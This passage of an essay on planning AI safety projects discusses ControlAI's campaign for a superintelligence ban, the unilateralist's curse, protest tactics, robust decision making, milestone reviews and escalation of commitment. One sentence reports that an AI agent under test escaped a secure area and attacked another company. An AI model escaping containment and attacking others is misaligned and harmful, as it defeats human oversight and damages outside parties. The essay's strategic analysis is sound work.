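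Casar now wants a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. This is a much smaller request than a permanent ban, but it might delay superintelligence if companies would build it through recursive self-improvement.

### What else changed lawmakers' minds

Many events in 2026 could have worried lawmakers even without ControlAI's campaign. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked another company. In September, Narayan (2026) described several such incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. He also reported that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of this trend.

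People inside the AI companies also asked for help. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that governments be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

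Lawmakers gave the first 112 signatures before the summer, so none of this can explain them. Earlier AI progress and news coverage may have made those signatures easier to get, and lgonza and the co-author admit that some signatories might have reached similar views without a briefing. Still, few politicians anywhere had publicly expressed such views before ControlAI began asking, so ControlAI probably deserves most of the credit.

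It is much harder to credit ControlAI with the government's change of tone. On November 30, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans had to remain in control of AI, and proposed four principles for international talks: control at every level, transparency about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he attributed his position to a letter from the AI Security Institute and to conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, including Anthropic. The institute had warned him that AI capabilities could soon outpace people's ability to control them.

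Burnham may have had political reasons not to credit a campaign for a ban he had just rejected. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, though under his predecessor. But his explanation supports the critic who wanted more funding for the institute. It is also consistent with AI companies' lobbying of ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, compared with about one for ControlAI, which mostly met lawmakers outside the government.

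In the United States, ControlAI had only about 1.2 full-time staff and had met 18 members of Congress by May, yet lawmakers also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. This suggests that events alone can produce such a bill, although ControlAI may have helped, since it was working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The timing of Casar's narrower proposal also suggests that events mattered, because he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement the day after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress.

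Much of the new support is for slowing or regulating AI, not for banning superintelligence. Amodei opposes a general pause. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, compared three other major proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator that could evaluate AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None is law. They could become steps towards a ban, but they could also satisfy lawmakers who might otherwise have supported one.

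ControlAI's most plausible contribution since the summer was its preparation. When the incidents drew attention to AI, it already had a draft bill, and within three days of the bill's introduction it could publish a letter from more than 70 lawmakers. A group that started in July would have struggled to do that by September. This preparation did not, however, make the government willing to pass the bill.

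### The forecast that ControlAI tested

The experts' forecast was unusually easy to test. Suppose ControlAI had started 90% sure that the experts were right. Suppose that 5% of briefed lawmakers would sign if the experts were right, and 50% if they were wrong. If four of the first ten lawmakers then signed, the chance that the experts were right would fall to about 4%. Ten meetings might take a small team a few weeks, so if nobody had signed, ControlAI could have changed its approach with little lost.

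Like the 1% forecast in the five-organization game, this forecast could have been wrong without anyone finding out, because an organization that accepted it had no reason to brief politicians. The error would come to light only if someone ignored the advice and briefed them anyway.

ControlAI's own account is the main evidence of what the experts predicted, and it doesn't name them or give their exact words. If they only meant that politicians would refuse to discuss extinction or sign anything about it, they were clearly wrong about a sizable minority, but if they meant that the government would not pass a law, they have been right so far. Nobody has tested whether the campaigns they recommended would have achieved more, because nobody ran both kinds under the same conditions.

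ControlAI also made a forecast in March, when Miotti wrote that 2026 would be the year to turn its momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change". With less than a month of the year left, the closest result is Burnham's principles, which are not yet policy.

The case therefore gives a planner good reason to act against a forecast when the forecast is about what particular people will do if asked, hardly anyone has asked them, and asking takes little effort. Even then, asking could harm other groups, since a bad briefing could make a lawmaker less willing to meet the next one. The case gives much less reason to dismiss forecasts about a treaty. From ten meetings with members of Parliament, a planner can learn whether members will sign a statement, but almost nothing about whether the US and Chinese governments would accept a ban.

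The treaty group could still learn from how ControlAI divided up its goal. It could look for other forecasts of this kind among the conditions for a treaty, such as a claim that Chinese engineers would never discuss inspections with foreigners, and test them by asking. It would have to keep relying on forecasts it can't easily check for the other conditions, including whether signatures ever lead to a law.

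## Limiting losses that fall on other people

A founder who follows the principle of affordable loss counts only what their own group could lose. When a group gives a bad briefing, it loses an afternoon. But if the briefing convinces a minister that everyone who worries about superintelligence is a crank, it does far more harm to other groups, which never agreed to take that risk.

A failed AI safety project can harm people outside it by damaging a whole cause, speeding up an AI race or closing off a policy. This is less of a problem in business, where a failed company mostly loses money that its investors chose to put in.

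Consider a project that costs its founders 1. It has a 5% chance of benefiting the world by 100, a 3% chance of doing 200 of harm to other people, and otherwise no effect. The founders can easily afford it, but its expected value is

**−1 + 5% × 100 − 3% × 200 = −2**

The project would be worth doing if the chance of harm were below 2%, but nobody can reliably tell 2% from 3%. Experience won't help much, because 92% of the time the founders would see nothing happen.

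Spreading money over many such projects doesn't solve the problem. An investor who puts 1 into each of a hundred companies, each with a 5% chance of paying back 100, can expect a profit of 400 and can lose at most 100. A funder who backs a hundred projects like the one above can expect five successes and three disasters, which would leave the world 200 worse off.

Some ways of funding good work would make this worse. In an "impact market", investors fund a project and can later sell certificates for its results to a funder who rewards success. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) points out that certificates for a disaster are worth nothing, the same as those for a project that had no effect. If the funder paid in full for the benefits, investors in the project above could expect a profit of 4 even if everyone knew it would do more harm than good. One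 reader suggested requiring collateral that participants would lose if the project did harm. But the collateral would have to exceed about 133 to make this project unprofitable, and few founders who can afford to lose 1 could post that much, even for a good project.

### How the harm spreads

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, suggests that AI policy may be the riskiest field the organization recommends. People dispute whether the field is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work involves groups with conflicting interests. Global health is safer because it is large and established, and its results can often be measured.

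The harm can be severe. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning money to give it away. FTX's collapse in 2022 and the fraud charges against him damaged the reputation of the causes he said he wanted to help.

Less noticeable harms are probably more common. 80,000 Hours once promoted well-paid jobs as a way to fund charities, partly because the idea brought easy publicity, and many people still think this is its main advice. It also believes that announcing its research on careers led others to delay similar projects. The treaty group could do similar harm by announcing an inspection program and later abandoning it, because the announcement could discourage other engineers from starting one.

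### The unilateralist's curse

Harm becomes more likely when several groups could each launch the same project. If a project is harmful and each of five groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one launches it is

**1 − 0.9^5 = 41%**

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In its model, unselfish and unbiased groups each estimate the project's value with some random error and go ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. With ten groups, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 41% to 65%.

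These figures assume that the groups make independent mistakes. AI safety groups that read the same forums and consult the same advisers will often make the same mistakes, which brings the chance of a launch closer to 10% and makes their agreement less reassuring.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium could make a bomb of unprecedented power and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on such a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his disclosure did more harm than good.

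"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes that groups that could each launch a project alone should become reluctant enough to do so to cancel out the bias toward launching it. The groups could share their evidence, let an existing institution decide, or vote.

Each of these can also block good projects. The next table compares the harmful project with a good one whose merits are hard to see, so each group has only a 40% chance of approving it.

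| Approvals needed from the five groups | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 92% |
| Two | 8% | 66% |
| Three (a majority) | 0.9% | 32% |
| Five | 0.001% | 1% |

How much agreement to require depends on how bad the worst result could be. If the harmful project would do 200 units of damage and the good one is worth 100, requiring two approvals is best, with an expected total of +50 from the two projects, compared with +30 under majority voting and +10 if any group can act alone. Majority voting is best if the damage would be 1,000, and letting each group act alone is best if it would be only 20.

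Groups that can't consult each other can each require a higher estimate of a project's value before acting. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the projects' true values and the errors in the estimates both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With four groups, any of which could start the project alone, each should act only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. A project with a true value of −1 would then go ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, but a mildly good project, worth 0.5, would go ahead only 77% of the time instead of 99%.

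Some people would be this cautious without a rule. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes scientists deciding whether to write a paper that may be dangerous. Each can reason that their own decision matters only if nobody else writes it, in which case the others probably thought it was a bad idea. But if they all stay silent for this reason, their silence isn't evidence against the paper, so in equilibrium those who favor writing it do so only some of the time. With 15 scientists who are each right 75% of the time, a harmful paper would appear 99% of the time if they all trusted their own judgment, about 43% if they reasoned this way, and under 2% if they voted.

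### The case for acting alone

Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that people already face too much pressure to conform. Dissenters risk losing their friends, funding and promotions, and in some places their freedom. He would rather people argue about a project's specific harms than appeal to a general rule against acting alone.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle would have made history go better. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should leak them. But Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did damage.

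Both sides can cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Hornbein lists him among people who did a lot of good by acting alone. 80,000 Hours treats him as a warning, because he quarreled with his colleagues, the hospital demoted him, and doctors abandoned handwashing for decades. He was probably right to start without everyone's agreement, but he needed other doctors to adopt the practice.

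Hornbein's advice works best when people can foresee the possible harms. He accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, and instructions for evading AI inspections would be more like weapons technology than like handwashing.

Too much deference could stop an organization from trying a worthwhile plan. If ControlAI had needed a majority of policy experts to approve its plan in 2024, it might never have briefed a politician. However, the experts' main objection was that politicians wouldn't listen, which is a reason to expect the plan to fail but doesn't by itself suggest it would do harm.

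### Does AI safety need bolder founders?

Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argues that the field gives researchers too much status compared with people who start organizations. Kidd works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and acknowledges a conflict of interest. He estimates that the number of working researchers grows by 25% a year, which would make the field about six times as large in eight years. He wants it to be ten to a hundred times as large, and thinks this requires more founders. He also thinks that people who worry about catastrophe tend to be cautious, so the field has to make a special effort to attract people who take risks.

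One critic replied that the central examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind, all of which build the technology that people in the field worry about. The critic expected that encouraging young people to found organizations would mostly produce companies that sell those laboratories training environments, which are simulated tasks for training AI models. The critic guessed, without confidence, that this makes things worse.

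Kidd answered that he knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promote it. The critic said the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more companies would follow.

Counting organizations can't show whether the good they do outweighs the harm. If Anthropic and OpenAI each did a hundred times as much harm as a typical organization does good, their harm would outweigh the good done by all 150. The answer also depends on whether those two companies count, and on what would have happened without them. Someone who thinks other companies would have built equally powerful AI just as soon, with less attention to safety, may consider Anthropic and OpenAI a benefit.

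Even a company that makes AI safer could speed up the AI race. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* encourages safety-minded founders by comparing their opportunity to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that helped the internet economy grow. The comparison is a good argument for a founder who wants safe AI soon, but the treaty group would have to count faster AI development as a possible harm.

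Another reader argued that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Investors in ordinary companies can back many risky founders because they can lose no more than they invested in each company. In AI safety, both the possible harm and the possible benefit are unlimited, so backing a variety of risky projects may not do good on average.

Kidd doubted that most new safety organizations could do much harm, since so many people throughout the economy are already working to advance AI. He made exceptions for a new frontier AI company and for a "toxic advocacy org".

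That reply seems right for most projects. A weekly seminar or a small interpretability study might waste money, but it is unlikely to set back the field. A funder can accept a high risk that a project achieves nothing while strictly limiting the risk that it does serious harm. The treaty group, for example, can tolerate ten failed inspection methods more easily than one leak of a company's secrets.

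### How advocacy might backfire

Disruptive protest is one danger. On December 2, 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency about the danger from AI and their willingness to take drastic measures. Some may hesitate because they fear putting people off.

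Experimental evidence supports this fear. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. In them, extreme tactics reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement.

Evidence from environmental protests is more encouraging. In experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), people thought worse of extreme protesters, but in one experiment they also became more concerned about climate change. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments with 485 and 455 participants. In the first, adding a radical group to a campaign raised support for the moderates, and in the second it lowered support for the radicals.

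*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* describes surveys of 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil tried to block a motorway around London. Support for a more moderate climate group rose. The study used a real protest rather than an invented news story, but it had no comparison group, so it is hard to rule out other causes.

The moderates may benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals, which is easier in a large movement like climate activism. Many people have heard of at most one or two AI safety groups. A hunger strike mainly endangers the striker, unlike a blockade. The treaty group needs officials to trust it with sensitive sites, so it probably has more to lose from disruptive protest than a group whose main aim is publicity.

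A second worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants stayed concerned about present dangers such as bias and misinformation even after reading warnings of catastrophe. The result is fairly strong evidence about public opinion, but legislatures have limited time, so one AI bill could still displace another.

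Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that concerns about jobs or surveillance may help put extinction on the agenda. Some AI safety advocates have worried that attention to these issues would displace extinction instead.

Trying to turn public concern about AI into an organized popular movement might also backfire, and Leicht argues against it in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. One danger is that the issue could become partisan. Americans mostly discussed gun control as a way to prevent crime until 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship towards politics. That change served the association well, but ratifying a US treaty requires two-thirds of the Senate, so a campaign for one may fail if it wins over one party by alienating the other.

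There is also evidence against this so far. Kidd notes that the Trump allies Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene joined child-safety campaigners and the advocacy group Encode AI to defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. With the public this hostile to AI, a movement may form whatever the treaty group does, and if the group stayed out, others would decide what the movement demands.

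### A separate limit for harm

Before launching a project, the founders should list what could go wrong and who would bear each loss. For the treaty group's mock inspection of a data center, the list might look like this:

| What could go wrong | Who would lose | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| The method doesn't work | The group, which loses two months | Mostly |
| The sensors reveal customers' data | The customers and the data center's owner | No |
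| The press reports that the inspectors were easy to fool | Everyone who wants a treaty | Slowly |
| The published method shows companies how to hide a training run | Everyone the treaty would protect | No |

The group's affordable loss of two months covers only the first row.

Next, the group should consult outsiders, including some who would bear the losses. It could ask a data-center security engineer, another treaty group and a former official who opposes the treaty. Each should answer before hearing the others' views, so that one confident person doesn't sway the rest. The group should ask two separate questions, whether the project would achieve anything and whether it could do serious harm. 80,000 Hours regards a prediction that a project will be useless as a weak reason to stop, but it advises dropping the project if a significant minority of informed people expect it to do significant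 harm.

It is difficult to choose how large that minority should be. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If one objection were enough to block a project, five advisers who each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly expecting serious harm would block 41% of good projects. Requiring two objections would reduce the figure to 8%. But if even one adviser identifies a specific flaw, such as a sensor that records customers' names, the project should stop until someone fixes it.

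The group should then look for reversible steps. It could test the sensors on invented data, show the method to a few governments before publishing it, and invite journalists only after a successful trial, since a bad first impression is hard to change. A pilot limits what the funder spends, but starting small is not enough by itself to protect other people, because a leak from one data center could do as much damage as a leak from a full program.

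Finally, the group should set a limit on harm to others, separate from its budget. It might refuse any project with more than a 0.5% chance of causing 200 or more units of harm. The project described at the beginning would fail this test because its chance is 3%.

A group that has already subtracted the expected harm from the expected benefit still needs a separate limit, because founders tend to overestimate the benefits of their own projects and small probabilities of harm are hard to estimate. The people who would suffer the harm also haven't agreed to trade it for someone else's benefit. The limit will sometimes block a very good project, such as one with the same 3% chance of harm and a 5% chance of a gain of 1,000. People outside the group, including some of those at risk, should decide whether to make an exception.

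A limit on harm can also justify safeguards that affordable loss would discourage. Suppose the founders could reduce the chance of harm from 3% to 0.5% by spending another 2. The project's expected value would rise from −2 to +1, but founders who counted only their own losses would see their costs triple for no benefit.

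## Choosing a method, setting review points and dividing the work

After ruling out projects likely to hurt other people, a group can plan the remaining ones using different methods. The treaty group, for example, might build a sensor, look for a friendly ministry and run a course for researchers. These projects differ in how predictable they are and in how soon anyone would notice a failure.

### Matching the method to the project

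The columns below show the conditions that suit each way of planning, with an AI safety project that roughly meets them.

| | Expected-value planning | Effectuation | Staged commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Many similar past cases | None that people trust | Poor now, but a first stage would improve the estimate |
| Influence over the outcome | Can be low, if the estimate allows for it | High, because new partners can change what is possible | Low enough that the team can't explain away a bad result |
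| Speed of feedback | Can be slow, because past cases supply the evidence | Weeks, as partners commit or decline | Faster than the spending |
| Cap on losses | The funder can bear the whole loss | Each attempt is small enough to repeat | Most of the money can wait for the first result |
| Deadline | Can be too near for a pilot | Loose, because the direction may change | Later than the first result |
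| Example | Another round of a course that has already trained hundreds of AI safety researchers | Finding the first government to host a mock inspection | Building a tamper-resistant sensor |

The people who run the course can count how many earlier students found work in the field and what each one cost to train, so a funder can compare the course with others. They can't measure how much safer those students made AI. Nobody has comparable figures for governments that host mock inspections, but the group can ask several governments whether they would host one and find out within weeks. The group can also test whether the sensor detects tampering before it pays for a hundred of them.

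A planner should look for base rates first, because using them takes little work. If there are none, the planner should next ask whether a cheap first stage would produce a clear result before most of the money is due. Effectuation is most useful when the answer depends mainly on who agrees to join.

Some important work fits none of the columns. For example, there is no good base rate for persuading the Chinese government to accept a ban, a small group has little influence over the outcome, and feedback is slow. The group could give this work a small fixed budget. It could also choose a plan that does reasonably well whether or not China agrees, so that it doesn't have to settle how likely agreement is.

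### Comparing plans without agreed probabilities

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, developed a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best response, so people who dislike the response argue about the prediction. Robust decision making starts with a plan instead, as Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. The planners then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again.

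One user was a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the agency expected. It failed in about 120. Most of these failures came from a combination of less rain, less of that rain reaching underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. Failures fell to about 30 if the agency kept the same plan but checked every five years for a growing gap between supply and demand, and acted when it found one. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 futures.

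Nobody claimed that the 200 futures were equally likely, so these figures don't mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. The figures also come from RAND's own model and account of the project. But most of the improvement came from checking and adjusting, which is encouraging for a group that can't predict much.

The method can also show which assumption a disagreement depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that this assumption was one of the two that mattered most. Under almost any other assumption about what Congress would pay, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

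The treaty group could do a rough version on paper. In this example, which uses invented scores, it rates three plans from 0 to 10 in each of the four futures it considered earlier, and treats 5 as good enough.

| Plan | Accident, superintelligence possible by 2028 | Accident, not possible before 2035 | No accident, possible by 2028 | No accident, not possible before 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public campaign | 1 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
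| Inspection method | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Inspection method, then a public campaign from 2028 if there is no accident | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The third plan is good enough in three futures and the others in two. The group can then ask what it would have to believe to prefer one of the others. If an accident has a 50% chance whether or not superintelligence is possible by 2028, the third plan has the highest expected score as long as the chance that superintelligence is possible by then is between 30% and 75%. Two colleagues who put that chance at 40% and 70% don't need to resolve their disagreement to choose the third plan.

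One challenge that Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise in *Tough enough?* is that choosing the plan that is good enough in the most futures may still depend on hidden probabilities. The public campaign and the inspection method are each good enough in two of the four futures. If the group split the last future into three versions, the campaign would be good enough in four out of six and the inspection method in only two, although nothing about the world had changed. The group should therefore pay more attention to where each plan fails than to how many futures it passes.

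### Many bets or one

Suppose a funder backs twenty projects, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The people running any one project will probably fail, and if they can run only one six-year campaign at a time, a thirty-year career gives them five attempts and about a 23% chance of ever succeeding.

A participant in *When Action Beats Prediction*, a discussion on the business forum Commoncog, thinks this is why investors and operators need different ways of thinking. Investors can spread their money, think in expected returns and accept that a good decision sometimes turns out badly. Operators make one bet after another and put their own time into each. Effectuation seems to have some place in investing, since the angel investors who emphasized control had fewer failures than the others, although the participant sees little or none.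 The difference between investors and operators still explains why a funder may want the treaty group to try something very risky while its staff prefer a project that leaves them with a useful skill or a working sensor if the treaty fails.

The funder's 64% is too high if an early superintelligence could make all the projects fail at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives too soon for any of them to matter, and each project has a 10% chance of succeeding otherwise. Each project's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success drops to 44%.

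Funders and organizations also have to decide who does what. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tried to plan for the whole field by listing risks and ways to prevent them. Even five or so risks produced about 25 scenarios, 125 steps and potentially thousands of things to do. BlueDot found a short list of milestones more useful, such as making it technically possible to control advanced AI and getting companies to deploy only AI they can control. Different organizations could then take responsibility for different milestones. But the milestones turned out to overlap. For example, a few companies or governments might gain too much power while others were still working on coordination.

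Dividing the work matters most when success requires several things at once. Suppose a treaty needs both workable inspections and a willing US government. Each has a 10% chance if no team works on it, 30% if one does and 45% if two do. Two teams working on inspections would give the treaty at most a 4.5% chance (45% × 10%), while one team on each would give it up to 9% (30% × 30%). The treaty group therefore has a good reason to work on inspections while ControlAI briefs lawmakers, even if some of the treaty group's staff would also be good at briefing lawmakers.

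### What a milestone can tell a funder

Suppose a funder thinks the treaty group's campaign has a 5% chance of winning, meaning that governments sign a binding agreement that uses the group's inspection method. The funder and the group set a six-month milestone, which is that at least four of ten named ministries assign an engineer to repeat the group's demonstration. They estimate that 60% of winning campaigns would reach this milestone, compared with 15% of losing ones.

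Out of 1,000 such campaigns, 50 would win, and 30 of these would reach the milestone. Of the 950 that would lose, about 142 would reach it. A campaign that reaches the milestone therefore has a 17% chance of winning (30 in 172), compared with 2.4% (20 in 828) for one that misses it.

Whether the funder should continue at a 2.4% chance of success also depends on what a win is worth and how much money stopping would save. Suppose a win is worth $60 million and the project costs $3 million. Committing the full amount at the start breaks even at a 5% chance of success. If stopping at the review would save $1.8 million, continuing breaks even at 3%, because the other $1.2 million is already spent. The funder should therefore continue at 17% and stop at 2.4%. The plan is worth about $0.3 million with this review and nothing if the funder commits the full amount at the start.

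When only $0.9 million is left to spend, the break-even chance drops to 1.5%. It can therefore be rational to grow less willing to stop as a project nears its end.

The 60% and 15% are guesses, so the funder should check whether other values would change the decision. If 30% of losing campaigns would reach the milestone, rather than 15%, a campaign that misses it has a 2.9% chance of winning, which is still just low enough to justify stopping. If only 40% of winning campaigns would reach it, rather than 60%, the chance after a miss is 3.6%, and stopping would be a mistake. The rule makes sense only if at least half of winning campaigns would get four engineers within six months.

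Some milestones are much too easy, as the first row of this table shows.

| Milestone | Winning campaigns that reach it | Losing campaigns that reach it | Chance of winning after reaching it | Chance after missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold ten meetings with officials | 98% | 90% | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| Four of ten ministries assign an engineer | 60% | 15% | 17% | 2.4% |
| A head of government endorses the method | 10% | 1% | 34% | 4.6% |

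About 90% of campaigns would hold their ten meetings with ministries, so the funder would learn almost nothing from a campaign that reached this milestone. A group that sets its own milestones will be tempted to choose an easy one like this, and may then report reaching it as progress. It might also choose ten ministries it already knows are friendly, so the funder should see the list beforehand.

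Missing an easy milestone can still be a good reason to stop. This makes easy milestones useful near the end of a project, when only a very low estimate of the chance of success would justify stopping. Getting the endorsement would be a strong reason to expand, but failing to get it would hardly change the estimate.

### Should a funder ignore early results?

*Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that early results reveal very little about whether work on AI is succeeding. It compares the problem to poker, where a strong professional's edge over a competent player is about 5% of the money wagered. Luck can hide that edge for roughly a hundred thousand hands, and humanity gets only one hand. The essay also cites the analysts Robert McNamara brought into the US Defense Department, who saw casualty statistics and kill ratios improve while the United States was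 losing the Vietnam War.

The essay concludes that people can't tell when to change course or what to change to. It recommends a varied portfolio, including some ideas that most people find unpromising, so that the field doesn't all rush after the same opportunity. Funders should then hold these bets for a decade, as a venture fund does, without moving money in response to noisy early results.

The case for variety is strong, but the comparison with venture funds only partly supports the rest of the argument. These funds raise money for terms of about ten years, but they usually invest in each company in rounds, and a company that has made no progress may not get another round.

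Whether a funder should ignore early results depends on how noisy those results are. Suppose a funder can afford to fund twenty projects to completion, each with a 5% chance of success. It could instead stop every project that misses a milestone and use the savings to start equally promising ones.

| Review | Eventual winners kept | Average share of a full budget spent per project | Expected successes |
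|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| After a quarter of the money; 60% of winners and 15% of losers pass | 60% | 38% | 1.6 |
| After half of the money; same pass rates | 60% | 59% | 1.0 |
| After a quarter of the money; 50% of winners and 40% of losers pass | 50% | 55% | 0.9 |

A review helps if the share of successes it keeps is larger than the share of the money it spends. An early review with a fairly good milestone increases the number of successes by more than half. The same review halfway through makes almost no difference, and a review based on a very noisy milestone is slightly worse than no review, which is consistent with *Playing in the dark*.

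The table also assumes that the funder can find more than fifty good projects. If there are only twenty, the money saved by stopping may go to something worse, so the funder should be slower to stop.

The essay's advice is best for results far removed from the goal, such as a rise in public concern or a model's score on a safety benchmark. It is much less convincing for a sensor that fails its test or ten ministries that decline to lend an engineer.

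### Why people keep going

People sometimes put more into a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In Staw's 1976 experiment, some students chose which of an imaginary company's two divisions should receive a sum of money, and others were told that somebody else had chosen. All of them then saw how that division had done and divided a second sum between the two. Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it more of the second sum than any other group did.

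Later studies have only partly confirmed this. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people, who had $20 million to divide in the second round. If the first choice had gone badly, people who had made it themselves gave it $8.4 million on average, and people who had inherited it gave $7.0 million. People did give more when they were responsible for the choice, but both groups gave a failing choice less than a successful one, the reverse of Staw's result. In another replication, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), 365 people invested more in the more promising projects.

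Experiments with imaginary money may not show much about how people behave when their jobs depend on a project, so evidence from drug companies is more relevant. Guedj and Scharfstein studied 235 possible cancer drugs in *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004). Young companies were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase of human trials to the second, but their drugs then had worse results and were less likely to win approval. The pattern was stronger in young companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein think managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug. A campaign group with one goal and a generous donor is in much the same position.

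Having many projects may not prevent this. Guenzel and Liu (2023), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, examined more than 11,000 drug projects whose trials had met their targets. Companies later suspended 28% of them, but were less likely to suspend a project if its trial had run late. A one-standard-deviation increase in the delay lowered the chance of suspension by four percentage points. Crowded trial sites and exchange rates, which are unrelated to a drug's quality, had similar effects when they made trials slower or more expensive. The effects were about as large in companies with many other drugs, and much larger when the same chief executive stayed throughout. Some of this persistence may have helped patients, because it led to more drugs for rare diseases.

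Rules fixed in advance help more when someone other than the decision-maker sets them. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five ways to reduce senior executives' bias toward keeping a failing product. Giving the executives better information did little, as did asking them to choose their own stopping rule at launch. A rule set by someone else worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but neither removed the bias completely.

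A small experiment also supports bringing in new decision-makers. In *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024) asked students to find letters in a text. Students who had set their own target and missed it planned to spend 71% of their remaining time on the same task, compared with 51% for those who took over a target that someone else had set and missed. However, the second group may just have split their time evenly, since 51% is so close to half.

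A near miss can defeat both remedies. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) told some MBA students that a new product had to win at least 25% of its market. It then won 23.75%. About 73% of these students chose to continue, compared with 51% of those who saw the same result but had no minimum. Among students who had not launched the product themselves, the figures were 69% and 35%. The students seem to have treated the minimum as a target almost within reach. This was only a classroom exercise, but a funder who hears that three ministries have said yes and a fourth is "very close" will probably be tempted to continue for the same reason.

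People may also hide the evidence that would trigger a rule. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) reports that closer monitoring and new decision-makers made bank lenders less likely to stick with bad loans, but some lenders avoided marking borrowers as riskier so that nobody would step in. The treaty group therefore shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own demonstration worked.

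*Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) found that companies that drop projects tend to run more of them, fund them in sequence, employ people to manage the whole portfolio and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. The study doesn't show that these habits cause companies to stop the right projects, but an AI safety funder could cheaply reward efficient abandonment by promising to consider the staff of a well-run, abandoned project first for its next grant.

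### A plan for $3 million and eighteen months

Suppose the treaty group receives $3 million for January 2027 to June 2028, and its twelve people cost $125,000 a month in total. Its plan could fit on a page.

| | |
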